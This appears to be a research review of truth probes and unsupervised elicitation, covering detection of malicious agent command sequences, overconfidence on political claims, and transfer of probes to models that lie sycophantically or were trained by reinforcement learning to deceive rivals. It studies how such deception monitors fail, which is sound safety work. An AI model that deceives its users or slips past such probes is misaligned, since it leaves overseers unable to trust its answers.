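In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (the version of the blog post on Anthropic's website), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores on balanced data to "salient non-truth features like answer length". However, the paper's appendix describes safe and malicious sequences as similar in length.

Both statements can be true. If lengths vary widely but have the same distribution in both groups, a probe that follows length will do no better than guessing. Similar lengths across the groups therefore prevent a technique from succeeding by measuring length, but it can still fail by measuring length instead of truth. To support the explanation in the post, the researchers would have to show that the truth scores rise or fall with length, and they report no such measurement.

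Another difference between the groups could have raised the scores. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. Consider a detector that recognises only this weaker model's commands and gives every other sequence the same score. It would rank 58% of the safe sequences above all the malicious ones and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of:

$$0.58 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.42) = 0.79$$

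This is higher than every result on the unbalanced sets except the 0.87, and the detector would reach it without any information about malicious commands. The feature would also be prominent in a training set that was 99% safe. It splits the sequences nearly in half, so if it were as strong in the activations as truth, it would have about 25 times the variance. The unsupervised techniques did not reach 0.79, so they probably did not isolate the feature, but it may have contributed to their scores. It may also have contributed to the 0.87, though there is no obvious reason why a probe trained on number comparisons would detect it. Repeating the test without the affected sequences would show whether the feature contributed to these scores.

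Two features of the prompt may have lowered the scores instead. The researchers formatted it as a conversation with an assistant, using special markers that a purely pretrained model has had little chance to learn. They also told the model to treat certain kinds of command as suspicious even when the task required them, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would flag some sequences labeled "safe".

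### What an AUROC of 0.87 means when failures are rare

AUROC does not depend on how common malicious sequences are, but the number of false alarms does.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 sequences are malicious, so 100 are malicious and 9,900 are safe. Calculating the false alarms also requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common one is that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.87 then means that the two averages are about 1.59 standard deviations apart. The table shows what these assumptions imply for the three AUROC values from the experiment.

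| AUROC | Safe sequences flagged in order to catch 80 of the 100 malicious ones | Malicious sequences among the 100 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | about 2,240 | about 21 |
| 0.75 | about 4,510 | about 8 |
| 0.67 | about 5,810 | about 4 |

If the developer wanted to catch 80% of malicious sequences, even the best probe would raise 28 false alarms for each one it caught. The probe would be more useful for deciding which sequences to check first. Someone with time to read only 100 sequences would find about 21 malicious ones with the probe's help and about one by choosing at random.

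These figures depend strongly on the assumption. Suppose instead that 74% of the malicious sequences scored above every safe one, and the rest were indistinguishable from safe ones. The AUROC would still be 0.87, but the 100 most suspicious sequences would include about 74 malicious ones. For a search like this, researchers would need to report both the AUROC and how many failures a technique finds within a fixed number of checks.

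### Rebalancing with rough labels

Researchers can correct an imbalance by repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight, but they need labels to know which examples are rare. For unlabelled data, Canavan and colleagues suggest labelling the training set roughly with a weak classifier, such as a zero-shot prompt, and then resampling based on those labels, though they did not test this.

A simple calculation shows why it may achieve little. Take the same 10,000 sequences and a weak classifier that is right about 75% of each kind:

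| | Malicious | Safe | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 2,475 | 2.9% |
| Not flagged | 25 | 7,425 | 0.3% |

A sample drawn equally from the two rows would look balanced by the rough labels, but only 1.6% of it would be malicious. In the one-dimensional illustration, the variance due to truth would rise from 0.04 to 0.06.

The classifier would do much better if it wrongly flagged only 1% of the safe sequences. The sample would then be about 22% malicious, and the variance would be 0.68. But the yes/no verdicts of such a classifier would have an AUROC of 0.87, as high as the best result in the experiment, so a developer who had it would have less need of the technique it was meant to help.

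Using only the most extreme scores is more promising. With an AUROC of 0.75 and the normal distributions assumed earlier, the 100 most suspicious and 100 least suspicious sequences would together be about 4% malicious, giving a variance of 0.15. Shrivastava and colleagues tried a similar selection for bootstrapped prompting, keeping the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions out of 512 examples. In the first round, the selection helped on TruthfulQA but made little difference on GSM8K or Alpaca. Over several rounds, it was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

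The data were already roughly balanced, so the experiment shows only whether confident labels make better examples. If 1% of the sequences were malicious, 512 examples would contain about five malicious ones. Even if the model ranked the sequences perfectly, about 59 of the 64 labelled malicious would be safe.

Rebalancing could also make a feature other than truth more prominent. The new sample will be split evenly on whatever the weak classifier responds to. If the classifier tends to flag long sequences, the sample will contain many long and many short ones, and length will vary far more than truth does. A PCA probe trained on this sample might then pick up length instead of truth. Canavan and colleagues warn that prominent non-truth features could cause problems for rebalancing, as could questions with no definite answer, which a rough classifier would have to label one way or the other.

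If the training set contains no malicious sequences, resampling cannot add them, but changing the normalisation might still help. Researchers could measure the effect of the last word on a balanced set of easy, labelled claims and subtract it from the hard examples. Correctness would then leave a constant difference between the two halves of each pair, even if every claim had the same answer. CCS could in principle use this difference, but PCA could not, because it relies on differences that vary across pairs. The subtraction would work only if the last word had almost exactly the same effect in both datasets, because any leftover effect would satisfy the CCS loss as well as truth does.

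## Experiments with questions that have no definite answer

Every command sequence in Ctrl-Z was labelled safe or malicious, and every maths solution was right or wrong. Real collections of questions also include some that a model should not answer either way. Claims that answer these questions should get truth scores in the middle of the range, but Canavan and colleagues found that no unsupervised or easy-to-hard technique reliably scored them that way.

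### Why a question may lack an answer

Some questions have answers that the model never learned. How a minor politician voted on a budget in 1987 is on record, but a model that wasn't trained on that record can only guess. A middling score would be more useful here than a confident one, which would be little more reliable than a coin toss, because the developer could tell from it that the answer has to come from another source.

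Other questions are ambiguous. "Istanbul is in Europe" is true of only part of the city, so a very high or very low score would hide the need to choose an interpretation first.

Normative questions are about what people ought to do or value. Two people can agree on every fact about gun crime and still disagree about whether the law should protect gun ownership. Philosophers dispute whether answers to normative questions can be true or false. Even if they can, there is no agreed way to check the contested ones, and a model's confident answer would probably reflect whose opinions it had learned.

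Confident scores on such questions can do damage when a developer uses them as a reward. If liberal or conservative claims reliably score high, an assistant trained on the scores will learn to state those claims as facts.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) defines a third verdict besides true and false, which covers many questions with no definite answer. A statement is "neither" if the model's knowledge doesn't sufficiently support either the statement or its negation. The paper's examples are statements about things absent from the training data, contested claims and claims that leave out necessary detail.

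### Maths solutions mixed with political claims

Canavan and colleagues tested normative questions by combining the GSM8K solutions with statements from Political Ideologies, a dataset of typically liberal and conservative positions. Because the maths claims answer questions, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write a question for each political statement, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The model also reworded the statements to contain only claims that nobody could objectively mark right or wrong.

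The model tested was Llama 3.1 70B. Both kinds of example ended with the same unfinished sentence, "I think this claim is". A good technique would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to political claims.

The researchers measured the first two requirements with the AUROC on the maths solutions alone. For the third, they defined relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores on GSM8K and $P$ the scores on the political claims, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$:

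$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The denominator is the variance of a pool made up of equal parts maths and political scores, so the ratio is the share of that variance that comes from differences among the maths solutions. Here are three cases in which the maths scores have a variance of 4:

| Political scores | $\text{Var}(P)$ | Distance between averages | Relative confidence |
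|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the maths scores | 4 | 0 | 2 / (2 + 2) = 50% |
| Tightly clustered at the maths average | 0.04 | 0 | 2 / (2 + 0.02) = 99% |
| Tightly clustered far from the maths average | 0.04 | 10 | 2 / (2 + 0.02 + 25) = 7% |

The second case is the desired one. In the third, the technique gives all the political claims nearly the same extreme score, so it rightly does worse on the measure.

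Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so it can be used to compare prompts with probes even though their scores have different units. However, the measure treats the average maths score as the neutral point, which works only if about half of the solutions are correct. A faultless technique that scores correct solutions 2, incorrect ones −2 and every political claim 0 would get 100% on a balanced set. If 90% of the solutions were correct, it would get only 53%, because the average maths score would rise from 0 to 1.6. The GSM8K set here is balanced, so the measure suits it, but it would need adjusting for unbalanced sets like those in the previous section.

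### Confident scores on political claims

Some techniques reached an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard techniques reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, the political scores would be spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores if both sets had the same average. Canavan and colleagues write in their blog post that the techniques were often at least as confident on the political questions as on the maths.

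As an upper bound, the researchers trained a supervised probe on the correct maths labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim. It did well on both measures, so Llama's activations contain a direction that separates correct maths solutions from incorrect ones and varies little across political claims. The other probes failed to find this direction.

The ceiling for prompts is harder to interpret. Its examples label the maths correctly and the politics "indeterminate", but the truth score compares only "True" and "False". If the model gave "indeterminate" a probability of 0.95, "True" 0.04 and "False" 0.01, the score would be log 4, or about 1.4, the same as if it gave "True" 0.8 and "False" 0.2. A prompt can therefore lead the model to answer "indeterminate" without moving the score towards the middle.

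### Why CCS separated maths from politics

CCS sorted the examples by the dataset they came from. A probe that does this scores maths solutions differently from political claims, whether or not the solutions are correct. If the maths scores clustered around 2 and the political scores around −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, relative confidence would be about 3%.

The confidence term in the CCS loss helps explain this. On a political claim, the desired output is 0.5 for both halves of the contrast pair, and the loss treats that as a failure. With equal numbers of maths and political examples, the loss would prefer the wrong probe by a wide margin:

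| Probe | Loss per maths pair | Loss per political pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about maths, undecided about politics | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| "Yes" to all maths, "No" to all politics | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

(Both probes give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 whenever they take a side.)

Dropping the confidence term would not help, because CCS needs it to rule out a probe that is undecided about everything.

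The confidence term explains why CCS takes a side on political claims, but not why it ignored whether the maths was correct. A probe that judged the solutions correctly and split the political claims by party would also have an average loss of 0.01. CCS probably separated the examples by source because a worked calculation and a political argument differ in almost every respect, which makes the difference easy to find in the activations. As with "Banana" and "Shed", this only requires the model to represent the combination of the topic and the last word.

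PCA has no confidence term, but it has a similar bias. It picks the direction with the most variance, and political claims add almost none along a direction that places them all near the middle.

### Why bootstrapping favoured liberal answers

Bootstrapped few-shot prompting ranked the maths solutions well, but Canavan and colleagues report that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, a failure that the maths results would not reveal.

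The method has no label for "undecided". If the model initially gives liberal answers slightly higher scores, the next prompt will contain more liberal answers marked "True" and more conservative ones marked "False". The model can continue that pattern, so a weak preference can become a consistent one after a few rounds. The experiment doesn't show where the initial preference came from, though the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts also mostly scored left-leaning statements higher.

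On LIAR, the technique followed political leaning instead of factual accuracy. In this experiment it could follow both, correctness on one half of the data and party on the other, because the political claims have no correct labels. A developer who checked it only on questions with known answers would see a good AUROC and have no reason to suspect its answers to the other questions.

One possible change is to let the method assign "indeterminate" as a third label and count that word in the score. The model would still have to pick which claims get the label, and an early mistake could spread in the same way. The easy-to-hard probe lacks suitable examples for a different reason. Its training data are comparisons between two numbers, and every comparison is definitely true or false.

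### Is this a fair test?

Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic, and that its two halves differ so much that some techniques sorted examples by source. A real set of research questions would more likely contain answerable and unanswerable questions on the same subject. With a mixture this obvious, a developer could also separate the topics and run CCS on each.

This objection mostly undermines the CCS result as evidence about real data. It does less to explain the failure of the bootstrapped prompts, which were overconfident about politics even though they distinguished right from wrong solutions. Separating the topics also wouldn't stop the confidence term from penalizing intermediate answers. CCS trained only on political claims would still have to give each one a confident answer to get a low loss, and sorting the claims by party would be an obvious way to do that.

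A more serious problem is the use of normative claims to represent questions that are too hard for the model. The paper's motivating example is a vague conceptual research question that the model doesn't know enough to answer. Political claims are different because a pretrained model has read many arguments about them. People tend to write "I think this claim is true" about claims they agree with, so a high probability for "True" may accurately predict what a typical author would write next. On an obscure factual question, the model has fewer opinions to imitate, so its scores might fall in the middle anyway.

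Other researchers have begun to treat these cases separately. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses two sets of statements that have no truth value in the real world. One contains invented names that a model should never have seen, and the other contains names from fiction, such as words in Dothraki, that it may well recognise. Contested political claims are closer to the second set because they are familiar but not matters of fact.

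The experiment shows that the techniques are overconfident on familiar claims that have no agreed answer, but this dataset cannot show whether they are also overconfident on facts that the model never learned. Questions about events after the model's training would test this better, because researchers could look up the answers, which could not have been in the training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using such data in future work.

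### Probes with a third verdict

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the assumption that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, which implies that any loss of support for a claim is support for its negation. A model with no information about a town has no grounds for saying that the town is in a certain country or that it isn't.

CCS makes this assumption too. Its consistency term penalises giving both statements in a pair a low probability, and its confidence term penalises giving both 0.5, so a probe can't leave a question undecided without increasing its loss.

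A middling score from an ordinary probe is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe found nothing relevant. They instead train three detectors, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and convert the outputs into three probabilities. Their method uses the activations at every word of a statement, whereas most truth probes use only those at the last word.

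They tested it on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class, they generated names from the letter patterns of real ones, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

Conformal prediction let the ordinary two-way probes abstain. It uses separate labelled examples to convert a probe's score into a set of plausible labels that contains the right label at a fixed rate, such as 90%. A statement counted as "neither" unless its set contained exactly one label, "true" or "false". The two-way probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. The three-way probe did substantially better and also transferred best to the other subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which supports the objection to a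 single line.

These results make a third verdict look promising, but the method doesn't solve the developer's problem. It needs labelled examples of all three classes, and the conformal guarantee holds only if new examples resemble the labelled ones.

A probe could also recognise invented names such as "Staakess" and "Marbate" as strange words without detecting any lack of support for the claim. Good transfer between subjects doesn't rule this out, because the "neither" statements contain strange words in every subject. The political claims contain none, so such a probe might not recognise them as "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements need further validation as a stand-in for unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee that invented names are absent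 from training data that outsiders cannot inspect. A more direct test would use familiar names in an unfamiliar relation, such as an unreported meeting between two well-known politicians.

### Moral questions scored as if they had answers

The opposite approach is to treat normative questions as having right answers and test whether a technique finds them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used ICM to label moral judgements with four pretrained models. On 2,024 judgements from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, every model's labels were at least 81% accurate.

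The experiments also used ETHICS, which groups its questions by moral framework. On everyday moral judgements, ICM raised the smaller Llama model from 65% to 86% and Mistral-7B from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two events, it raised both models only to 60%, from 52% for Llama and 49% for Mistral.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with human annotators. The Norm Bank paper describes the dataset as a record of what its participants think, and ETHICS used annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain and discarded ambiguous items. The results are therefore good evidence that ICM can recover widely shared moral opinions. They are compatible with the overconfidence on political claims, because a method that must answer "True" or "False" will look accurate where people agree and overconfident where they don't. ETHICS leaves out the items that would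 show this overconfidence.

Alizadeh and colleagues also measured social bias with 8,094 statements that a certain group has, or should have, a certain human right. ICM failed to affirm the right for 4.1% of the statements, compared with 12.0% for the pretrained models and 9.9% for versions trained as chatbots. But whether poor people "have" the right to own property depends on the country and on whether the right is legal or moral. The test counts every answer except agreement as an error, so marking every statement "True" would give a perfect score. Since mutual predictability favours uniform labels, part of the improvement may come from this tendency rather than from less biased judgement.

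In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) directly raised a model's consistency on moral questions. They had the model argue about dilemmas from classic novels and trained it to produce the arguments that it judged better. On other moral benchmarks, the trained model was more decisive, and its choices depended less on the order of the options. It remained vulnerable to sycophancy and to changes in how a question was framed, and the researchers conclude that training can improve this kind of consistency without improving moral judgement. Greater decisiveness may even be undesirable when a question has no agreed answer.

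## Studies that train on labelled data and test on different data

A developer who cannot label the hard set can usually label something easier. With correct labels, training no longer has to rely on consistency or on whichever feature is most prominent. The remaining difficulty is transfer, since the probe must still track truth on a task for which it had no labels. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, a probe trained on number comparisons gave the best result on command sequences, but it tracked political leaning on politicians' statements. Other studies have found similarly mixed results, and several help explain them.

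### From easy questions to hard ones

The most favourable evidence comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). They gave Llama-2-70B labelled easy questions and tested it on hard ones. The questions came from four collections: grade-school science, high-school and college science and maths, trivia that requires several facts, and GSM8K. They separated easy from hard by measures such as school grade, expert rating, length and number of reasoning steps.

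Their main measure compares three accuracies, all on hard questions:

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

"Easy" and "Hard" are the accuracies with easy and hard labelled examples, and "Unsupervised" is the accuracy of a zero-shot prompt. If Easy were 58%, Hard 60% and Unsupervised 50%, easy labels would recover 8 of the 10 percentage points between Unsupervised and Hard, or 80% of the gap. The measured recovery was usually between 70% and 100%. Few-shot prompts, linear probes and fine-tuning mostly gave similar results, although fine-tuning transferred less well on GSM8K.

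Training on easy questions sometimes worked better than training on hard ones. People make more mistakes on hard questions, so the researchers gave the hard labels twice the error rate of the easy ones. With errors in 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones, a probe trained on high-school questions did better on college questions than one trained on college questions.

On college science questions, 8th-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%. The decline is modest for such a large difference in difficulty, but it suggests that easy labels become somewhat less useful as that difference grows.

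The measure may also make recovery look easier than it is. Its baseline is a zero-shot prompt, so it counts learning the answer format as success, and Shrivastava and colleagues later found that even random labels can close more than half of such a gap. Hase and colleagues tested for this with trivially simple examples in the right format and found that accuracy still depended on the difficulty of the examples, so format cannot explain the whole effect.

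The ceiling set by training on hard labels was also low, because the researchers used only eight or ten labelled examples in each prompt and 160 for each probe or fine-tuned model to keep enough hard questions for testing. Recovering the full gap therefore means that a few easy labels were as useful as a few hard ones, not as useful as thousands of hard ones, which can teach a model something new.

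More importantly, the easy and hard questions were alike in most other respects. Both came from schoolbooks or similar material, and people knew the answers to all of them. A probe that tracked agreement with textbooks would have done as well on the college questions as one that tracked truth.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to make errors whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. Researchers could then train a probe on prompts without the marker, where the model answered correctly, and test it on prompts with the marker.

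*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that probes on the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer, even when the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging because a method that reads only the output would have repeated the error.

However, the quirky models' activations contained a correct answer for probes to find, because the models could already do the tasks before they were trained to make errors, and they still had to answer correctly when the marker was absent. If a model learned a false belief from its pretraining text, its activations might not contain the correct answer at all. The quirky models therefore show that probes can recover the correct answer when a marker triggers the error, which is easier than recovering it when the model has only learned the false one.

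### Several kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer between many more kinds of data. They trained linear probes on five types of statement:

- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- facts about the world;
- logical inferences;
- facts within fiction, such as who carried the One Ring to Mordor;
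- judgements about whether an action is wrong.

The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of its own type, and probes trained on one type generally did well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

Two other datasets gave very different results. In the first, the model answered science and maths questions, then answered again after a user with impressive credentials, such as a professor of physics at Stanford, had suggested an answer. Sometimes the model switched to the user's answer, which the researchers count as a sycophantic lie. They paired each such case with one in which the same user suggested the answer the model already preferred. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone could not distinguish them.

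Probes trained on the five types of statement had an AUROC of about 0.55 on this dataset, barely better than guessing. The result was similar for only the questions that the model had first answered correctly, where the lie was also the wrong answer. A probe trained on the sycophancy data itself did very well, so the activations contained the information, but the direction learned by the probes trained on plain statements mostly did not capture it.

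This failure should concern developers because a probe that performs very well on facts, logic and definitions could miss cases in which a model gives a wrong answer because an expert suggested it. The result also fits the experiment by Canavan and colleagues in which the verdicts shifted towards a professor's stated answer.

The other dataset is harder to interpret because its prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies for breaking that instruction. On these labels, a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of whether the model followed the instruction would have 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A score this close to 0.5 shows that the prompt disturbed what the probes measured, although a low score on these labels isn't necessarily a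 fault in a truth probe.

### What joint training can show

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on each. They conclude that the model does have a direction that works across domains, but that training on a single domain fails to find it. After removing the shared directions from the activations, they also found more specialised directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere.

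A probe trained on one domain can combine general and specialised directions, and it transfers to other domains only to the extent that the general ones dominate. This explains why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether models have a general representation of truth.

Joint training used labels from every domain on which the probe then did well. The result shows that a shared direction exists, but not that a developer could find it without labels from the hard task. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible and warn that new kinds of deception may still escape detection.

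If the shared direction works on the dishonest-person dataset, it also cannot represent literal truth, because it has to score false statements above true ones there. It must represent something closer to "this is what an honest assistant would say here", or some mixture of features that fits all the labels.

The researchers can predict transfer very accurately from the angle between two probes, provided that they measure the angle in a suitable way. For probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, they use:

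$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, which gives more weight to directions along which the data vary more. For example, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second has a variance of 0.01, the weighted cosine is +0.98, because the second coordinate hardly changes between examples and has almost no effect on the scores.

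The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But a developer can't use it to predict poor transfer, because one of the two probes must be trained on labels from the test domain, which the developer doesn't have.

### Negation, counting and arithmetic

Transfer can fail even on much simpler statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements. They did this at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

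From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements without "not". On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A feature that records whether a city and a country belong together would produce this pattern:

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
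| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |

The last two columns match in the top two rows and differ in the bottom two, so labels for the top two rows cannot show which of the two properties the probe has learned.

The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the second dominated. The model seems to represent the link between Paris and France first, and only later combine it with the word "not".

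Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the same kind of claim about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city claims. A probe trained on the five-city claims themselves reached 0.82, so the information needed to judge them was available, but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

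On arithmetic with three operations, by contrast, even a probe trained on that task reached only 0.59 at layer 25 with a prompt that asked whether the equation was correct. The model had probably not worked out the result by the time it finished reading the equation, so any linear probe would have had little to find. Better labels on easy examples would help with the counting task but not with this one.

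In a more encouraging result, a probe trained on equations with a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, including negated ones. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether each statement was correct. This suggests that a probe trained on labels from one subject can work on an unrelated subject, at least when both tasks are easy for the model.

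### What number comparisons teach a probe

Canavan and colleagues used number comparisons from a dataset called larger_than as their easy set. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined earlier probes trained on this dataset and asked how much of their success the wording alone could explain.

Garg trained simple classifiers on fragments of the text, such as short runs of letters and words, without using a language model's activations. These classifiers were 97 to 99% accurate on new statements from larger_than and smaller_than. This is unsurprising because a statement that begins with a large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true. A probe's high accuracy on the easy set is therefore almost no evidence that it has found truth.

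The transfer results are more informative. The classifier trained on both number datasets was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, which is chance. The published probes, also trained on both datasets, were 97% accurate. Garg expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over wording that a probe achieves:

$$\frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

Clues in the wording of number comparisons cannot have helped with translations, so the probes must have used something in the activations that both tasks share. Number comparisons are evidently a reasonable source of labels, even though they are simple.

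The published probes were trained on both larger_than and smaller_than. A statement in larger_than is true exactly when the first number is larger, and the same property makes a statement in smaller_than false. Training on both datasets therefore rules out a probe that only checks which number is larger, but training on larger_than alone does not. The published probes' good transfer to translations doesn't guarantee equally good transfer for the easy-to-hard probe of Canavan and colleagues, whose easy set lacks smaller_than. Adding that dataset would be a simple way to find out whether this matters.

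Translations are also an easy test because their truth does not depend on values and no expert offers a wrong opinion about them. The same kind of probe can pass this test and still track political leaning on the LIAR dataset.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

In the failures on both negation and sycophancy, truth always occurs together with another property in the training data, but not in the test data. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game where the correct answer is always known.

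The prompt states a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. If the user is an ally, the model should report the bit correctly. If the user is a rival, it should report the opposite. Each situation then has two labels, the true value of the bit and the answer that the game calls for:

| | User is an ally | User is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Bit is 1** | true value 1, expected answer 1 | true value 1, expected answer 0 |
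| **Bit is 0** | true value 0, expected answer 0 | true value 0, expected answer 1 |

In the ally column, the label for the true value always equals the label for the expected answer. Training one probe to find the true value and another to find the expected answer, using only allies, therefore produces the same probe twice. No amount of data from that column can determine which of the two properties the probe measures.

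In the rival column, the labels are opposites, so the probe's two AUROCs must add up to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to every rival in the evaluation. A probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals, averaged over three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

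That comparison is partly confounded because the second probe had about twice as many training examples as well as labels from the rival column, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have found a copy of the input rather than something the model worked out. In a variant where an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both columns still reached 1.000 in the later layers, while one trained only on allies fell to 0.374 at one late layer. That model lied to rivals only about half the time.

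Aliasing doesn't force a probe to learn the wrong property. Two of the trained models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and on those models the ally-trained probes predicted the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When the labels fit more than one property, the one a probe learns depends on details of the model and the training.

Testing the probe on more ally examples does not show whether it will work on rivals either. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and compared two probes under one of them. One probe was trained on ally examples under that same instruction, the other on ally examples under a different instruction. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally examples, but on rival examples the first had an AUROC for the truth of 0.080 and the second 0.986.

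### Why easy sets are usually aliased

The same argument applies to almost any set of easy questions. People can label these questions reliably because they know the answers, so the true answer is also the one that people believe, that an expert would give and that a rater would approve. These answers differ only on questions where people are wrong, and the developer has no labels for those questions.

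| | People are right | People are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | true, and people believe it | true, but people reject it |
| **Claim is false** | false, and people reject it | false, but people believe it |

An easy set comes almost entirely from the left column. A probe trained on it could track either truth or human belief, and in both cases it would do equally well on every example the developer can check.

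Known misconceptions can supply some labels for the right column. For example, most people may be wrong about a piece of folk medicine while doctors know the answer. Training on such cases would discourage a probe from tracking popular belief, but it would not separate truth from expert opinion, because the labels come from experts. Discarded scientific theories might help a little more, but modern training text also includes the corrections, so truth and current expert opinion still match.

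Easy labels still rule out every property that doesn't match truth on the easy set, such as length, or political leaning in a set without politics. They also show which end of a direction means "true", which CCS and PCA cannot determine without help. But they don't rule out the properties that are hardest to tell from truth, including what the people who wrote the labels approve of.

### Choosing a layer

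The choice of layer may distinguish the candidates even if labels cannot. Several results favour the middle layers. Negation misled only the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues, and middle-layer probes worked best on the quirky models. In Jayabahu's game, for the models that lied consistently, the ally-trained probes also recovered the true bit at earlier layers and ranked it in reverse only at later ones. This pattern would make sense if a model first computes what is true and then computes what it will write.

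The layer boundaries vary, however. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to lie to rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 of 32. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer between arithmetic and city facts at layer 25 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who picked layer 25 because probes there handled negation well could therefore have picked a layer past the point where the probe starts to follow the expected answer. The developer would need labelled examples of both problems to find a layer that avoids them.

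### How quickly transfer declines

Studies of single datasets make it hard to tell how much the test data can differ from the training data before a probe stops working. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on data that differed from the test data by increasing amounts. Their probes predict whether a model's own answer to a question, or its summary of an article, is reliable. This task differs slightly from judging a claim, but it involves the same problem of transferring to new data.

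They score each probe by discarding the answers it rates least reliable and measuring how much this improves the average quality of the rest. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with a probe on middle-layer activations, which was among the more robust designs. The baseline is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no labels and so does not depend on the probe's training data.

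| Training data | Probe, short answers | Probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
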